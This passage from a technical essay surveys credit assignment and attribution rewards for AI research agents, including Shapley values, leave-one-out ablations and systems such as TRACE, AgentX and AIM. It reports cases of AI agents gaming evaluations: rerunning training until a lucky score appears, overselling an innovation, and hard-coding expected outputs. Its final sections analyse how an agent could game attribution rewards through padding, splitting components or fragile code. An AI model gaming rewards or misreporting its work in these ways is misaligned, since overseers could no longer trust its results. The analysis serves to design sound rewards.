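A rule is *incentive compatible* if, whenever the creator contributes to at least one route, the routes that give the creator the most credit are among the most valuable. Under the theorem, no rule that satisfies efficiency, nullity and submodularity is incentive compatible when there are at least two routes. Additivity implies submodularity, so the Shapley value isn't incentive compatible either. Doron-Arad and Mossel point out that the result also covers credit assigned in chronological order, so using dates, as Kotthoff and colleagues do, doesn't avoid the problem.

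The proof uses a simple example, scaled up here to round numbers. The creator can choose between two routes. The first is worth 1 and needs nobody else's work, so the creator would get the full credit of 1. The second is worth 100 but rests entirely on a colleague's earlier work, so the colleague would get all 100 and the creator would get 0. The creator therefore does better by choosing the route worth a hundredth as much, and the same argument works for any smaller fraction.

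The main step of the proof shows that a rule satisfying efficiency and submodularity cannot avoid this by considering the other route the creator could have taken. The proof splits the values into two parts, one for the chosen route and one for all the others. The second part adds nothing to the value of the chosen route, so efficiency leaves no credit to hand out for it. Submodularity then means that nobody can get more credit from the two parts together than from the chosen route alone. Both sets of credits add up to the same total, so they must be identical, and the routes not taken have no effect.

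The example is extreme because the creator adds nothing to the better route, but the problem also arises when the creator's work is essential. Suppose a route combines the creator's work with a library, and the two are worth 10 together but nothing separately. The Shapley value gives each 5. If the creator could write something alone that is worth 6, the creator would earn more by doing that.

Doron-Arad and Mossel avoid the problem by dropping submodularity, and additivity with it. One rule that then works divides the value of the chosen route equally among everyone who contributes to any route, including routes not taken. In the proof's example, the creator gets half of the resulting value, either 0.5 or 50, and so prefers the better route.

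Without additivity, the conditions no longer pick out a single rule. With additivity and a symmetry condition, which gives equal credit to people who contribute equally, the Shapley value is the only possibility. Doron-Arad and Mossel mention an alternative that weights each contributor by 1 plus the sum of what that person could achieve alone on each route. In the example, the creator's weight is 2 and the colleague's is 101, so the creator would get about 1.9 for the better route, compared with 50 under the Shapley value. Both rules still encourage the right choice.

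The equal split has practical problems as well. It pays the colleague half even when the creator doesn't use the colleague's work, and it would pay a full share to someone who made a trivial contribution to an unused route. It would also require a list of all the routes the creator could have taken.

### From solvers to components

Solver authors can copy their solvers or avoid working with others to protect their share of the credit, but the components of a training recipe, such as label filters and loss terms, don't choose strategies. Shapley values and leave-one-out effects therefore remain useful as descriptions of a finished recipe, and the theorem gives no reason to think they are wrong.

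Components can also make each other more useful, as the difficulty ratings and the schedule do, so their leave-one-out effects can add up to more than the total. This can't happen under a virtual best solver, where one solver can make another less useful but never more useful.

The agent that selects the components faces the creator's problem if its reward depends on credit for them. Suppose it can import a published optimizer that gains ten points or invent one that gains two. A rule that credits each component to its supplier, and rewards the agent only for its own, would give the agent more for the invention. On the speedrun's original track, imported techniques produced more of the total speedup than new ideas did, so such a rule would discourage some of the most useful work.

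Rewarding the agent for all its components, whoever invented them, removes that problem, but it can favor weaker systems if the reward is the sum of the components' leave-one-out effects. In the worked examples at the start, the redundant pair added 11 points but the agent would receive only 2 for it, while the pair that works only together added 10 and the agent would receive 20. With Shapley values, the agent would receive 11 and 10, but the outcome reward could give it the same amounts without any ablations.

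An attribution reward can avoid the theorem because it can be based on the accuracy of a statement, which doesn't require dividing up the value of a result. An agent that imports the published optimizer and correctly reports that all ten points came from it can earn the full attribution reward, as well as an outcome reward for the ten points.

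## Systems that reward or require correct attribution

Rewarding an agent for correctly stating the source of a gain is easy to confuse with two other practices. One is dividing an agent's reward among the steps it took, so that training reinforces the useful ones. The other is accepting a gain only after the agent or a checker has established its cause. The differences matter most when an agent gives a false explanation of a real gain.

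| Practice | Who works out the cause | Effect of a false explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a reward among steps | The training program | None |
| Rewarding a correct diagnosis | The agent | The agent loses reward |
| Refusing unexplained gains | The agent proposes a cause and a checker tests it | The system doesn't count the gain |

### Credit for the steps that helped

A language model may take many steps to answer a question, and a single reward at the end reinforces the useless steps along with the useful ones. Researchers call the task of telling the two apart *credit assignment*.

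*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents a method called SHARP for teams of agents. A planner splits a question into subtasks and gives each one to a worker, which searches the web or runs code. The same 8-billion-parameter model plays every role. After each attempt, the training program hides one worker's contribution, has the planner answer again, and calculates

credit = R(with the worker) − R(with the worker hidden)

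R is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so each credit is 1, 0 or −1. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. All the agents also share a reward for a correct answer and get a small reward for using their tools properly.

This calculation is a leave-one-out effect, although the paper describes it as an approximation of the Shapley value. If two workers find the same fact, hiding either one changes nothing and both get zero credit, as with the label filter and the loss term. After training, about 13% of worker calls had positive credit and 4% had negative credit. Hiding any one of the other 83% didn't change whether the answer was right, and the credits don't show which of those calls were redundant and which were useless.

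On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, accuracy rose from 47.00% without these credits to 50.76% with them. The test had only 200 questions, so the gain amounts to seven or eight more correct answers. Calculating the credits roughly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained agents used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

Zhu, Wu and Wang (2026), in *LOTAPO*, apply a similar idea to the searches of a single agent. A right-or-wrong score misses small contributions, so they measure how probable the model considers the correct answer. With S for the average log-probability of the tokens in that answer, the credit for a search is

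S(all searches) − S(this search replaced by a placeholder)

An earlier method, IGPO, compares S just before and just after each search, which amounts to a cumulative ablation in the order of the searches. If the question is where a film's director was born, one search might find the director's name and the next might find the birthplace. S might be −4 at the start, still −4 after the first search, and −1 after the second. IGPO would then give the first search 0 points and the second search 3 points.

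If replacing the name search in the finished transcript lowers S from −1 to −2, LOTAPO gives that search 1 point, and the birthplace search still gets 3. Even 1 point may be too little for the name search, because the birthplace query still contains the director's name.

Training compares each search's credit with the average credit for all searches in five attempts at the same question. If most of those searches did harm, one that did only a little harm is above average, and training would reinforce it. Zhu and colleagues therefore drop the signal whenever the comparison reverses the sign of the credit.

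Switching from IGPO's calculation to leave-one-out raised the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven question sets, from 27.3% to 28.5%. Adding the sign check raised it to 32.6%. Zhu and colleagues caution that the credit depends on the model and the rest of the transcript, and is not a formally established causal effect.

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, estimate Shapley values for a model's utterances, treating each utterance as a component. They train the model to negotiate and persuade in role-played conversations. To value a subset of utterances, they rebuild the conversation with only those utterances and the partner's replies to them. They then have two language models continue the conversation to the end twice, and average the scores. They sample up to 200 subsets per conversation and fit a weighted regression to approximate the Shapley values.

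In their worked example, Mia wants to finish a video game while Benjamin wants help with a speech. The expected score is 5.0 without any of Mia's four utterances and 8.0 with all of them. Her statement of what she wants gets 0.4 points of credit, her first offer 0.8, her refined offer 1.5 and her closing remark 0.3, which add up to the 3-point gain.

Feng and colleagues then rescale the credits so that the best utterance in a conversation gets 10 and the worst gets 0. The rescaled scores measure only how an utterance compares with the others in that conversation, so the closing remark gets 0 even though it helped slightly. A second model learns to predict these scores and supplies the reward during training.

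Each of the three papers includes an ablation with two parts switched on and off, so it is possible to calculate the interactions.

| Method and score | Neither part | One part alone | The other alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP: planner credit, worker credit (MuSiQue accuracy, %) | 47.00 | 47.60 | 48.00 | 50.76 | +2.16 |
| LOTAPO: leave-one-out, sign check (exact answers, %) | 27.3 | 28.5 | 28.2 | 32.6 | +3.2 |
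| SAVOIR: played-out conversations, Shapley values (goal score out of 10) | 6.68 | 6.89 | 6.96 | 7.18 | +0.01 |

In SHARP and LOTAPO, more than half of the gain appears only when both parts are present. The gains from SAVOIR's two parts appear to add up almost exactly, but the evidence is weaker. The test has only 14 scenarios, and Feng and colleagues write that the Shapley-only version uses the conversation's final outcome as the value of every subset. That would give every utterance zero credit, so they must have calculated something else.

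### Why step credit doesn't reward a true account

In all three methods, the training program calculates the credit, and the agent never has to state a cause. An agent could give a completely false account of why it succeeded and receive the same reward.

The credit also measures how much a worker helped the score, and an accurate report can lower the score. *Who Deserves the Reward?* gives the example of a question about which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that no formal parties existed yet, and the planner answered accordingly. With the worker hidden, the planner reasoned toward the Democratic-Republicans, a party that formed in the 1790s. The paper classifies this worker as harmful, so the answer without it must have scored better. Training on this credit would discourage the worker from giving an accurate report.

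A research agent could have the same problem. In Epoch AI's test, Claude Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs until one got a lucky score. Removing the lucky run would have lowered the final result, so leave-one-out credit would have reinforced repeating runs. Shapley credit wouldn't fix this, and it can also favor the worse of two choices, as the theorem in the previous section shows.

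Feng and colleagues asked five annotators to compare SAVOIR's division of credit with the earlier method's. The annotators found SAVOIR's fairer in 67% of comparisons and less fair in 16%. This is some evidence that the credits are sensible, but nobody knows how much a sentence in a negotiation truly contributes.

### A reward for naming the cause

An attribution reward needs cases in which the true cause is known. *TRACE* (Sun, Shi and He, 2026) creates such cases by simulation. Its program generates an advertising campaign, makes one hidden change halfway through, and produces the daily figures that would result. The agent investigates these figures with database queries and Python code, then has to choose the cause from a list of twelve options, one of which is that nothing happened.

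For some causes, the agent must also name the affected part of the audience. If people in one country become less likely to click on an advertisement, the overall figures may barely change, and the agent has to split the data by country to see the drop. In harder cases, the change affects only users with a particular combination of two attributes, such as mobile users in the United States.

The simulator also adds noise and misleading patterns, such as seasonal swings. A checking program is given the answer and rejects any case in which the visible data don't contain enough evidence to find it. Without this check, the reward would encourage confident guesses about questions the data can't answer.

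The reward for an answer is

r = 0.65 × A + 0.30 × F + 0.05 × P

P is 1 if the program can read the answer. F is 1 if the answer is completely right. A gives partial credit and is 0 if the cause is wrong. If the cause is right, A is 1 when the cause doesn't require naming part of the audience, and 0.5 + 0.5 × J when it does. J is the number of correctly named attributes divided by the number of distinct attributes that appear in either the agent's answer or the true one.

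Suppose the correct answer is that an advertisement has worn out among mobile users in the United States. An answer with the wrong cause earns 0.05. An answer with the right cause earns 0.375 if the audience is entirely wrong, about 0.54 if it gives only "United States" as the audience, and 1 if the audience is complete.

The term F makes a large difference. Without it, an agent that finds one of the two attributes already has 75% of the attribution reward, so it gains little by looking for the other. Sun and colleagues tested this with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. They first trained the model on 1,200 successful investigations by Claude Opus 4.8, then trained it further using the reward with or without F. The table shows how often the model trained with each reward gave a completely correct answer on 235 new cases.

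| | All cases | One attribute (115) | Two attributes (49) | No cause (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from examples only | 63.7% | 71% | 4% | 76% |
| Then trained with partial credit | 59.6% | 67% | 0% | 64% |
| Then trained with partial credit and F | 75.7% | 92% | 27% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5, without this training | 68.6% | 68% | 33% | 87% |

Reward training with partial credit alone made the model worse. With F included, the model outperformed Claude Opus 5, the best of the untrained models, and used about 12 tool calls per case, compared with 22 for the original Qwen model.

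The examples were necessary too. When Sun and colleagues applied the same reward to the original model without first showing it examples, accuracy rose from 15.9% to only 43.4%. The scoring program still could not read a third of its answers.

### False alarms and other failures

The trained model still missed nearly three quarters of the two-attribute cases, slightly more than Claude Opus 5 did. It also confused causes with similar symptoms. In 46 attempts it failed to recognize a drop in an advertisement's quality, and in 24 of those it blamed competitors. Both causes make clicks rarer and more expensive.

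The model's most worrying failure was on the cases in which nothing had happened. The example-trained model recognized 76% of them, but after training with F the share fell to 49%, and the model gave a false cause in about half of the cases. Sun and colleagues also tried a penalty for drifting too far from the example-trained model, which should have helped, but the share fell to 30%. With only 20 such cases, the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop from 76% to 49% is large enough to take seriously.

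The reward probably encourages these false alarms. The agent loses no more reward by blaming a cause that doesn't exist than by overlooking one that does. If most training cases have a real cause, naming one whenever the evidence is unclear earns more reward on average.

Much of the damage doesn't show up in the test results because fewer than 9% of the test cases have no cause. Based on the published accuracy for each type of case, Claude Opus 5 would beat the trained model if cases with no cause made up more than about 24% of the test. In machine-learning recipes, the share of parts that do nothing may well be higher than that. Four of the ten parts did nothing in the hypothetical speedrun recipe discussed earlier, and an agent with this habit would credit some of them with a gain.

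TRACE also requires less than an ablation study does. Each case has at most one real cause, so the agent never has to divide a gain among several components or notice that two of them work only together. The agent names the cause but doesn't estimate the size of the effect. Its answer must include supporting evidence, but the evidence doesn't affect the reward, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful investigation.

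### A gain from a gate that stayed shut

*AgentX* (2026) describes a system that does not count some gains. AgentX works on the recommendation algorithms of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. One part of it reads research papers and tests their ideas in models that predict what users will respond to.

Before each experiment, an agent must write down what it will change, why the change should help, and what the training logs should show if that explanation is right. For example, it might predict that a new gate will have an average activation above 0.5 after 1,000 steps, and specify that a value near zero would mean the gate has failed. The system then checks that the code makes the promised change and records every promised measurement. If the code fails this check, the coding agent gets up to three attempts before the system abandons the experiment.

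After training, ordinary software reads the score from the logs, so a language model can't make it up. A review step compares each link in the predicted chain of causes with the logs and marks it as verified, broken or unclear. The system treats the gain as explained only if every link is verified.

In one experiment, the agent added a gate from a published paper. With x for the signal entering the gate and V for a matrix of learned weights, the gate's output was

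x × tanh(V x)

The model's AUC rose by 0.0003. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random item the user responded to above a random one the user ignored. But according to the logs, the gate stayed near zero throughout training. The starting values of V were so small that tanh(V x) was almost zero, so the gate blocked nearly everything, including the signal the network learns from. AgentX didn't record the gain, because it didn't come from the gate working as intended.

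The agent then changed one line, making the output

x × (1 + tanh(V x))

When V is small, this version passes x through almost unchanged, and the network can learn from that starting point. The score rose by 0.0022, and every link was confirmed from the logs.

*AgentX* presents the case as proof that the rule is needed, since the system would otherwise have recorded the first result as a success. This is only partly convincing, because the system's list of successful recipes already requires a gain above 0.001, which would have excluded the 0.0003 gain. The check was more useful for diagnosis. A threshold would have rejected the gate as a weak idea, while the logs showed that the idea hadn't really been tried and what needed fixing.

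Checking the logs is different from running an ablation. The comparison with the baseline measures how much the score changed when the gate was added, and the logs show whether the gate was active. Neither establishes that the gate helped for the stated reason. For instance, the gate added weights, and a larger network may score higher whatever the weights are for. A third run with the same number of extra weights but no gate would test that explanation.

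The rule could also reject real improvements. Batch normalization clearly helps many networks, but its inventors' explanation may be wrong. If the logs had contradicted that explanation, a system like AgentX would not have counted batch normalization as an improvement until someone found a better explanation.

AgentX also runs a more conventional test. It adds modules from the 16 papers whose methods did best to the baseline one at a time and measures each module's add-one-in effect. A module passes if it raises the score in at least 24 of 32 experiments. If the experiments were independent, a useless module with an even chance of a positive result in each would pass only about 0.35% of the time. The test should therefore produce few false positives, but it would reject both the difficulty ratings and the schedule from the worked example, because neither has any effect alone.

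In a separate study of this part of the system, AgentX generated 214 combinations of published ideas. Of the 180 that finished running, 104 beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's production model, and two eventually qualified for launch. These results come from the whole system, so they don't show how much the attribution rule contributed.

### Compulsory ablations and audited ideas

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that can't start writing a paper until it has run ablations. The system takes a published machine-learning method, looks for a better one and writes it up. Once it has chosen its best idea, one agent plans a set of ablations, another runs them, and a critic decides whether they give a clean breakdown of the gain. If not, the system revises the method and compares the new version with the old one.

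The system accepts the revision only if its results are better, which weakens the incentive to simplify. If an ablation shows that a part does nothing, removing the part leaves the score the same, so the rule as described would keep the more complicated method. Karpathy's instructions for autoresearch handle this case better because they reward such simplifications. The unneeded part would at least appear in ScientistTwo's ablation results, where a reader could notice it.

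Nine experienced reviewers assessed 33 of the system's papers. They gave the ablations an average of 4.3 out of 5, the highest rating of any aspect, and considered them slightly better than those in accepted papers by human researchers. These ratings are encouraging, but a well-presented table doesn't show that the system retuned the ablated versions or used enough seeds. In the main text, Nam and colleagues test what several other stages contribute, including the simulated peer review, but not what the ablation stage contributes.

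In an audit of 49 papers, Nam and colleagues found that 11 described a method that didn't match the code. An ablation table in such a paper could credit a gain to a component that the program doesn't contain. They added a step in which one agent compares the paper with the code and another corrects the description, and all 49 then passed.

Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, make this comparison during the search. Their system keeps a pool of research ideas, sends the most promising ones to coding agents, and uses the scores to decide what to try next. If a coding agent receives one idea and implements another, the system credits the score to the wrong idea, which misdirects the rest of the search.

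An auditor in AIM therefore checks every result for four problems. It discards the result if the solution is trivial, doesn't meet the requirements of the task, or exploits the scoring program. The experiment still counts against the budget, but the system doesn't record its score or any lessons from it. If the only problem is that the code doesn't match the idea, the auditor rewrites the idea to describe what the code does and attaches the score to the new description.

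This seems a sensible way to save a useful result, since the experiment did test something. But the auditor compares a description with a program, and doesn't compare the program with and without a component. If the code matched the description, the auditor would have had no reason to object to the innovation that Claude Fable 5.1 oversold in Epoch AI's test, and only an ablation could correct a claim like that.

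AIM outperformed the strongest rival system on average across ten programming and model-development tasks, by 1.6 percentage points on one group and 4.9 on the other. Choi and colleagues changed several things at once, including how the system groups and selects ideas, so those leads don't show how much the auditor contributed.

### Training an agent to replicate papers

Unlike ScientistTwo and AIM, which rely on existing language models, Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter model trained to do research with reinforcement learning. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) removed individual results figures from 100 published papers. They trained Faraday to recreate most of these figures and kept the rest for testing. Faraday has an hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to recreate each figure, and it can use OpenAI's Codex to write code.

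If the reward depended on repeating a paper's ablations, Faraday would be learning attribution directly. The reward is more general than that. A model-based judge examines the code, the agent's transcript and the original figure, and scores each attempt on five points:

- how closely the new figure matches the original
- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
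- how sensibly the agent used its computing budget
- whether it followed its instructions and didn't cheat

None of these mentions ablations. If the missing figure shows an ablation, Faraday has to run it to do well, as it would any other experiment. But the rest of the paper is still available, and the text will often reveal which component is supposed to matter, so the agent would be confirming a known attribution rather than finding one. Hiding those passages and scoring the agent on which components it identified would make such a figure a test of attribution.

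The training seems to improve related habits. Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine-learning tasks, the kind it had trained on, and on 60% of the test tasks, which came from papers that apply AI to science. Falck and colleagues report that it was more likely to implement the mechanism behind a claim, while the other models sometimes hard-coded the expected output. This helps with attribution, because an ablation is uninformative if the agent faked the component being removed. But Faraday's reward doesn't require it to work out on its own which components produced a gain. TRACE's reward does require an agent to identify a cause, but its cases come from simulated advertising, where the program that scores the answer also planted the cause.

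## Designing a reward for accurate attribution: what it costs and how it could be gamed

Unlike in TRACE's simulated cases, nobody knows in advance what each part of a real training recipe contributes, so a grader has to find out by retraining with a part removed. An attribution reward could take at least four forms, which differ in how much of this retraining the grader does and in what the agent is rewarded for.

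### Four designs

Requiring an ablation table, as ScientistTwo does, takes the least compute of any design, because the grader trains nothing and checks only that the table covers the listed components. The agent gains nothing from making the table informative, so any of the cosmetic ablations described earlier would satisfy the requirement.

A stricter grader removes each component in turn, retrains the recipe, and withholds the reward if any component improves the score by less than a set minimum. This exposes idle parts, which an outcome reward leaves in place, but it also penalizes redundancy. With a minimum of two points, the label filter and the loss term would both fail, because removing either one alone lowers the score by only one point. An agent that then deleted both would lose 11 points, so it has to delete one part at a time and repeat the check.

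Shapley-style credit rewards the agent for the value of the components it supplied. If the agent gets no credit for imported components, the theorem of Doron-Arad and Mossel applies, and the agent may get more reward by choosing a worse recipe. If it gets credit for all of them, its credits just add up to the total gain.

In the fourth design, the agent must state each component's effect as a number. The grader then trains the recipe with and without some of the components and scores the agent's numbers by how close they are to the measured effects. TRACE does something similar for named causes, and researchers have trained models with rewards for accurate probabilities. No published system seems to do this for the parts of a training recipe, so the details that follow are an illustration.

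### Why squared error rewards an honest estimate

Let r be the effect the agent reports and M the effect the grader measures. The penalty is (r − M)². The agent is unsure of the true effect, and its beliefs have an average of μ and a variance of τ². The grader's measurement adds noise with an average of zero and a variance of s². The penalty the agent should expect is then

(r − μ)² + τ² + s²

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r equals μ, so the agent does best by reporting the effect it expects. A noisier rerun increases s² by the same amount whatever the agent reports, so it doesn't change the best report.

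Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that a component does nothing and a 30% chance that it saves 10 training steps, so the expected saving is 3 steps. If the penalty is the squared error, reporting 3 gives an expected penalty of 21, compared with 30 for reporting 0 and 70 for reporting 10. If the measurement has a standard deviation of 5 steps, all three penalties rise by 25 and their order doesn't change.

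Other penalties lead to different reports. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) argues that forecasters need to know in advance either the scoring function or which summary of their beliefs to report. The best report is the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error, as *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) explains. With absolute error, the agent in the example should report 0, but noise with a standard deviation of 5 steps would move its best report to about 2.4.

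The argument depends on the noise averaging to zero. If the grader never retunes the ablated versions, its measurements will tend to be too high, and the best report will be too high too. The grader also has to choose at random which components to check. If it checked only the ones the agent called important, the agent could avoid penalties by calling every doubtful component unimportant.

A numerical report also lets an unsure agent say that an effect is small. This is a better option than it had in TRACE, where it had to either name a cause or say that nothing happened.

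The rule also needs to cover missing answers. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast events, using the squared error of its probability as the penalty. One version of the rule set the penalty for a missing forecast at 1.0, the maximum, and another set it at 0.25, the penalty a 50% forecast always receives. An honest forecast never has an expected penalty above 0.25, so the model gains nothing by omitting a forecast under either version. Effects on a training score have no such upper limit. A simple solution is to treat a missing report as a claim of zero effect.

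### Adding an outcome reward

An accurate statement about a useless recipe gets the same reward as an accurate statement about a good one. An agent rewarded only for accuracy could add an ineffective component to the baseline, report an effect of zero, and stop. It therefore also needs an outcome reward, and the two rewards can conflict.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, dealt with a similar conflict when they trained a language model to answer questions and state its confidence. The model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and its stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports p, its expected reward is

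p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, the model would earn more from an answer that is certain to be wrong (0) than from one with an even chance of being right (about −0.19).

In the main experiment, accuracy was 63.0% with the ordinary reward and 62.1% with the combined one, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. This shows that a model can learn to report its uncertainty without losing much accuracy, at least when answers are easy to check.

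A research agent would face a similar choice between useful parts and predictable ones. Suppose the agent expects a new component to save 20 steps, with a standard deviation of 10 steps for its uncertainty and 5 for the rerun's noise. The expected penalty is 10² + 5² = 125. If the penalty's weight is 0.2, meaning each unit cancels 0.2 steps' worth of outcome reward, the component adds 20 steps' worth of reward but the penalty lowers it by 25, so the agent should leave the component out. At a weight of 0.05, the penalty lowers the reward by only about 6, and the component is worth adding.

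Giving the attribution reward a small weight reduces its conflict with the outcome reward, and comparing statements only within the same recipe removes most of it. Damani and colleagues used a training method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above average. A trainer could likewise freeze a finished recipe, have the agent write several attribution statements about it, and score them all against the same reruns. A recipe that is hard to predict would lower all the scores together, but only the differences between statements would affect training, so the outcome reward alone would determine the choice of recipe.

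*GRACE-DS* (2026) provides some evidence that the two rewards should stay separate. It describes an environment for data-science agents with a reward for following a sound process and a hidden test of the result. When the experimenters told agents to maximize the process reward, the hidden-test results could get worse while the process reward stayed near its usual level. The process reward didn't measure attribution, but an attribution reward could also stay steady while quality declined.

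### What the reruns cost

The speedrun's rule for records, which requires an average over eight seeds at least 0.00141 below the target loss, makes it possible to estimate the cost of checking attribution. If the noise is normally distributed, the rule's one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck corresponds to 3.09 standard errors, so

0.00141 = 3.09 × σ / √8

and the seed noise σ is about 0.0013. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), which concerns the track scored by training time, reports standard deviations of 0.00145 and 0.00093 for two recipes with ten runs each. Both are compatible with 0.0013, given so few runs. The second recipe was the first one with 30 fewer steps, and its loss was 0.00375 higher, so a difference of 0.001 is worth roughly eight steps on that track.

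To detect a difference of δ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the grader needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

runs of each version. For a difference of 0.001, that is about 27. A recipe with ten components has 11 leave-one-out versions, including the full recipe, so checking all ten takes 297 runs. The speedrun agents in May averaged about 1.4 H200-hours per run, which puts the total at around 420 GPU-hours. That is two days on an eight-GPU machine, or about a quarter of the longest agent runs in August. (The average includes runs that agents cut short, so the real cost would be somewhat higher.)

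The grader can cut this total by about a fifth by running the full recipe more often, because every comparison uses it. With 54 runs of the full recipe and 18 of each ablated version, the precision is the same and the total is 234 runs.

Ranking the components can take more runs. If two of them lower the loss by 0.003 and 0.002, a few runs can show that each one helps, but showing which helps more means detecting a difference of 0.001. Published ablations often have too few runs to show either. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) tested three components of a system that finds the step where an agent's work went wrong. After correction for multiple tests, none had a significant effect on accuracy. They may still help, but a grader that required significance would reject all three.

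Scoring a statement by squared error doesn't require a verdict on each component, so the grader can pick one of the ten at random and train the recipe once with it and once without it. A single check like this is very noisy. The grader needs a little over 100 checks to distinguish an exact statement from one that is off by 0.001 as reliably as in the calculation above, and about 12 if the error is 0.003. Training an agent involves many attempts, so the noise can average out, though it will slow learning.

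The grader should rerun the full recipe rather than reuse the eight runs that set the record. The recipe set the record partly because those runs came out well, so their average probably overstates its performance and would inflate every leave-one-out effect.

Running both versions on the same seeds can reduce the number of runs further. If ρ is the correlation between the two versions' scores on the same seed, the number of runs is multiplied by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the 27 runs to 14, and 0.8 reduces them to 6. Nobody has published these correlations for the speedrun. Scores vary little between reruns on one seed, so the correlation could be high, but this doesn't show that it is.

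*Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026), a personal blog post, trained seven extra small models and found that the initial weights caused much of the variation, while later randomness had little effect. Starting both versions from the same weights would therefore make the comparison less noisy, if both respond to those weights alike. The grader should draw the seeds after the agent has submitted its statement, so that the agent can't tune its recipe to them.

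Computing Shapley values takes 1,024 runs, one for each combination, which is about three and a half times as many as leave-one-out takes. Repeating each combination 27 times would take about 27,600 runs, but this is unnecessary because each Shapley value averages 512 comparisons, which cancels most of the noise. With one run per combination, the standard error of a Shapley value is about 0.0003, slightly smaller than that of a leave-one-out effect based on 27 runs of each version.

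Sampling can take even fewer runs. The grader draws a random order, adds the components one by one, and trains each of the 11 versions once. If the components don't interact, 27 orders match the precision of the leave-one-out check with the same number of runs, 297. But if interactions make a component's effect vary between orders with a standard deviation of 0.003, the grader needs about 99 orders, or 1,090 runs, and might as well run the full factorial.

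| Design | What earns the reward | Training runs for ten components |
|---|---|---|
| Required table | Submitting a table | None |
| Leave-one-out checks | Every component helping | 234 to 297 |
| Shapley-style credit | Supplying valuable components | About 300 to 1,024 |
| Scored statements | Estimating effects accurately | 2 per spot check |

A grader could avoid training altogether by asking a language model to predict the effect of removing a component. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on teams of four or five specialist AI agents, in some cases with an orchestrator to assign the work. They ran every subset of a team on planning tasks from the game Minecraft and compared the results with a model's predictions. The predictions used about a fifth as many tokens as the real runs but were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted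 success where the reduced team failed. GPT-5.4 predicted no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini.

The same experiments support replacing Shapley values with leave-one-out in some cases. Leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens and ranked the agents similarly when one of them was indispensable. But it did badly on an office-work benchmark where two agents had the same role. It gave most agents on that team almost no credit because the others could cover for them, while Shapley values credited them for what they added to smaller teams.

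### Padding, splitting and merging

An agent that expects an attribution reward can change the recipe to make the questions easier, most simply by adding components that do nothing. If the grader averages the penalty over components, the agent with the uncertain component above can add nine of these and report zero for each. Its average expected penalty falls from 125 to 35, although it understands the recipe no better.

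The grader could instead pay for improvement over a claim of zero, with a reward of

M² − (r − M)² = 2rM − r²

The best report is still μ, and its expected value is μ², so inert parts earn nothing. But large effects now earn far more than small ones. If two parts save 10 steps each and don't interact, honest reports earn 100 each, but the agent can earn 400 by describing them as one part that saves 20 steps. A part that makes training 20 steps slower would also earn 400. Comparing statements only within the same recipe is the better defense, because padding then gives no statement an advantage over the others.

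An agent can also raise a reward based on credit by merging or splitting components. If the reward is the sum of the leave-one-out effects, presenting the redundant filter and loss term as one component raises the reward for them from 2 points to 11. Presenting the difficulty ratings and the schedule as two components doubles the reward for them from 10 to 20.

Shapley values prevent this only if the agent gets the credit for every component. Suppose the agent's code and an imported library are worth 10 points together and nothing separately, so each gets 5. If the agent splits its code into two pieces that are both essential, each of the three components gets 3.3 points, and the agent gets 6.7 for the same work.

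The best protection is to not let the agent choose the list of components. Speedrun agents all start from the same script, so a program can list every difference between that script and the final recipe, and a separate model can group the differences into components. The grouping will sometimes be wrong, but the errors matter less if the grader picks one or two components at random and asks for the effect of removing them together. An agent that has noticed the overlap between the filter and the loss term would then report 11 points for the pair and 1 point for either alone. These questions also test whether the agent understands interactions, and each check still takes only two runs.

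### Removals that break the system

A part can also have a large leave-one-out effect because the program crashes without it. An agent rewarded for such effects could write its optimizer so that every part depends on all the others, and each would then seem responsible for the entire gain.

Lu and colleagues encountered this problem without anyone trying to game the measure. When a team of agents can't run after one is removed, researchers commonly give the team a score of zero. Lu and colleagues point out that this mixes up an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. To see how much the method of removal matters, they also tried keeping each agent's role and replacing only the language model behind it. They measured how evenly credit was spread among the agents, on a scale where 1 means equal shares. Teams with an orchestrator scored about 0.6 with removal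 and 0.8 to 0.9 with replacement.

Replacing a component and removing it can even change a score in opposite directions. In a team of medical agents, replacing the model behind three of the agents raised the score on an ethics test by 4 percentage points and left diagnostic accuracy unchanged. When Lu and colleagues removed three agents instead, the ethics score fell by 4.6 points. The agents' roles were evidently useful even where the original model was a poor choice for them.

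A grader of training recipes should therefore follow Newell's advice and replace a part instead of deleting it. The rules should specify the replacement before the agent starts, and the natural choice is whatever the baseline used in that place. If the program still crashes, the grader can cap the component's effect at the recipe's total gain. This limits the reward for fragile code, but an agent rewarded by leave-one-out credit could still collect the total gain several times, once for each component that causes a crash when replaced. If an agent's statements are scored only against other statements about the same recipe, the agent gains nothing by making the recipe fragile.

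### Untuned comparisons

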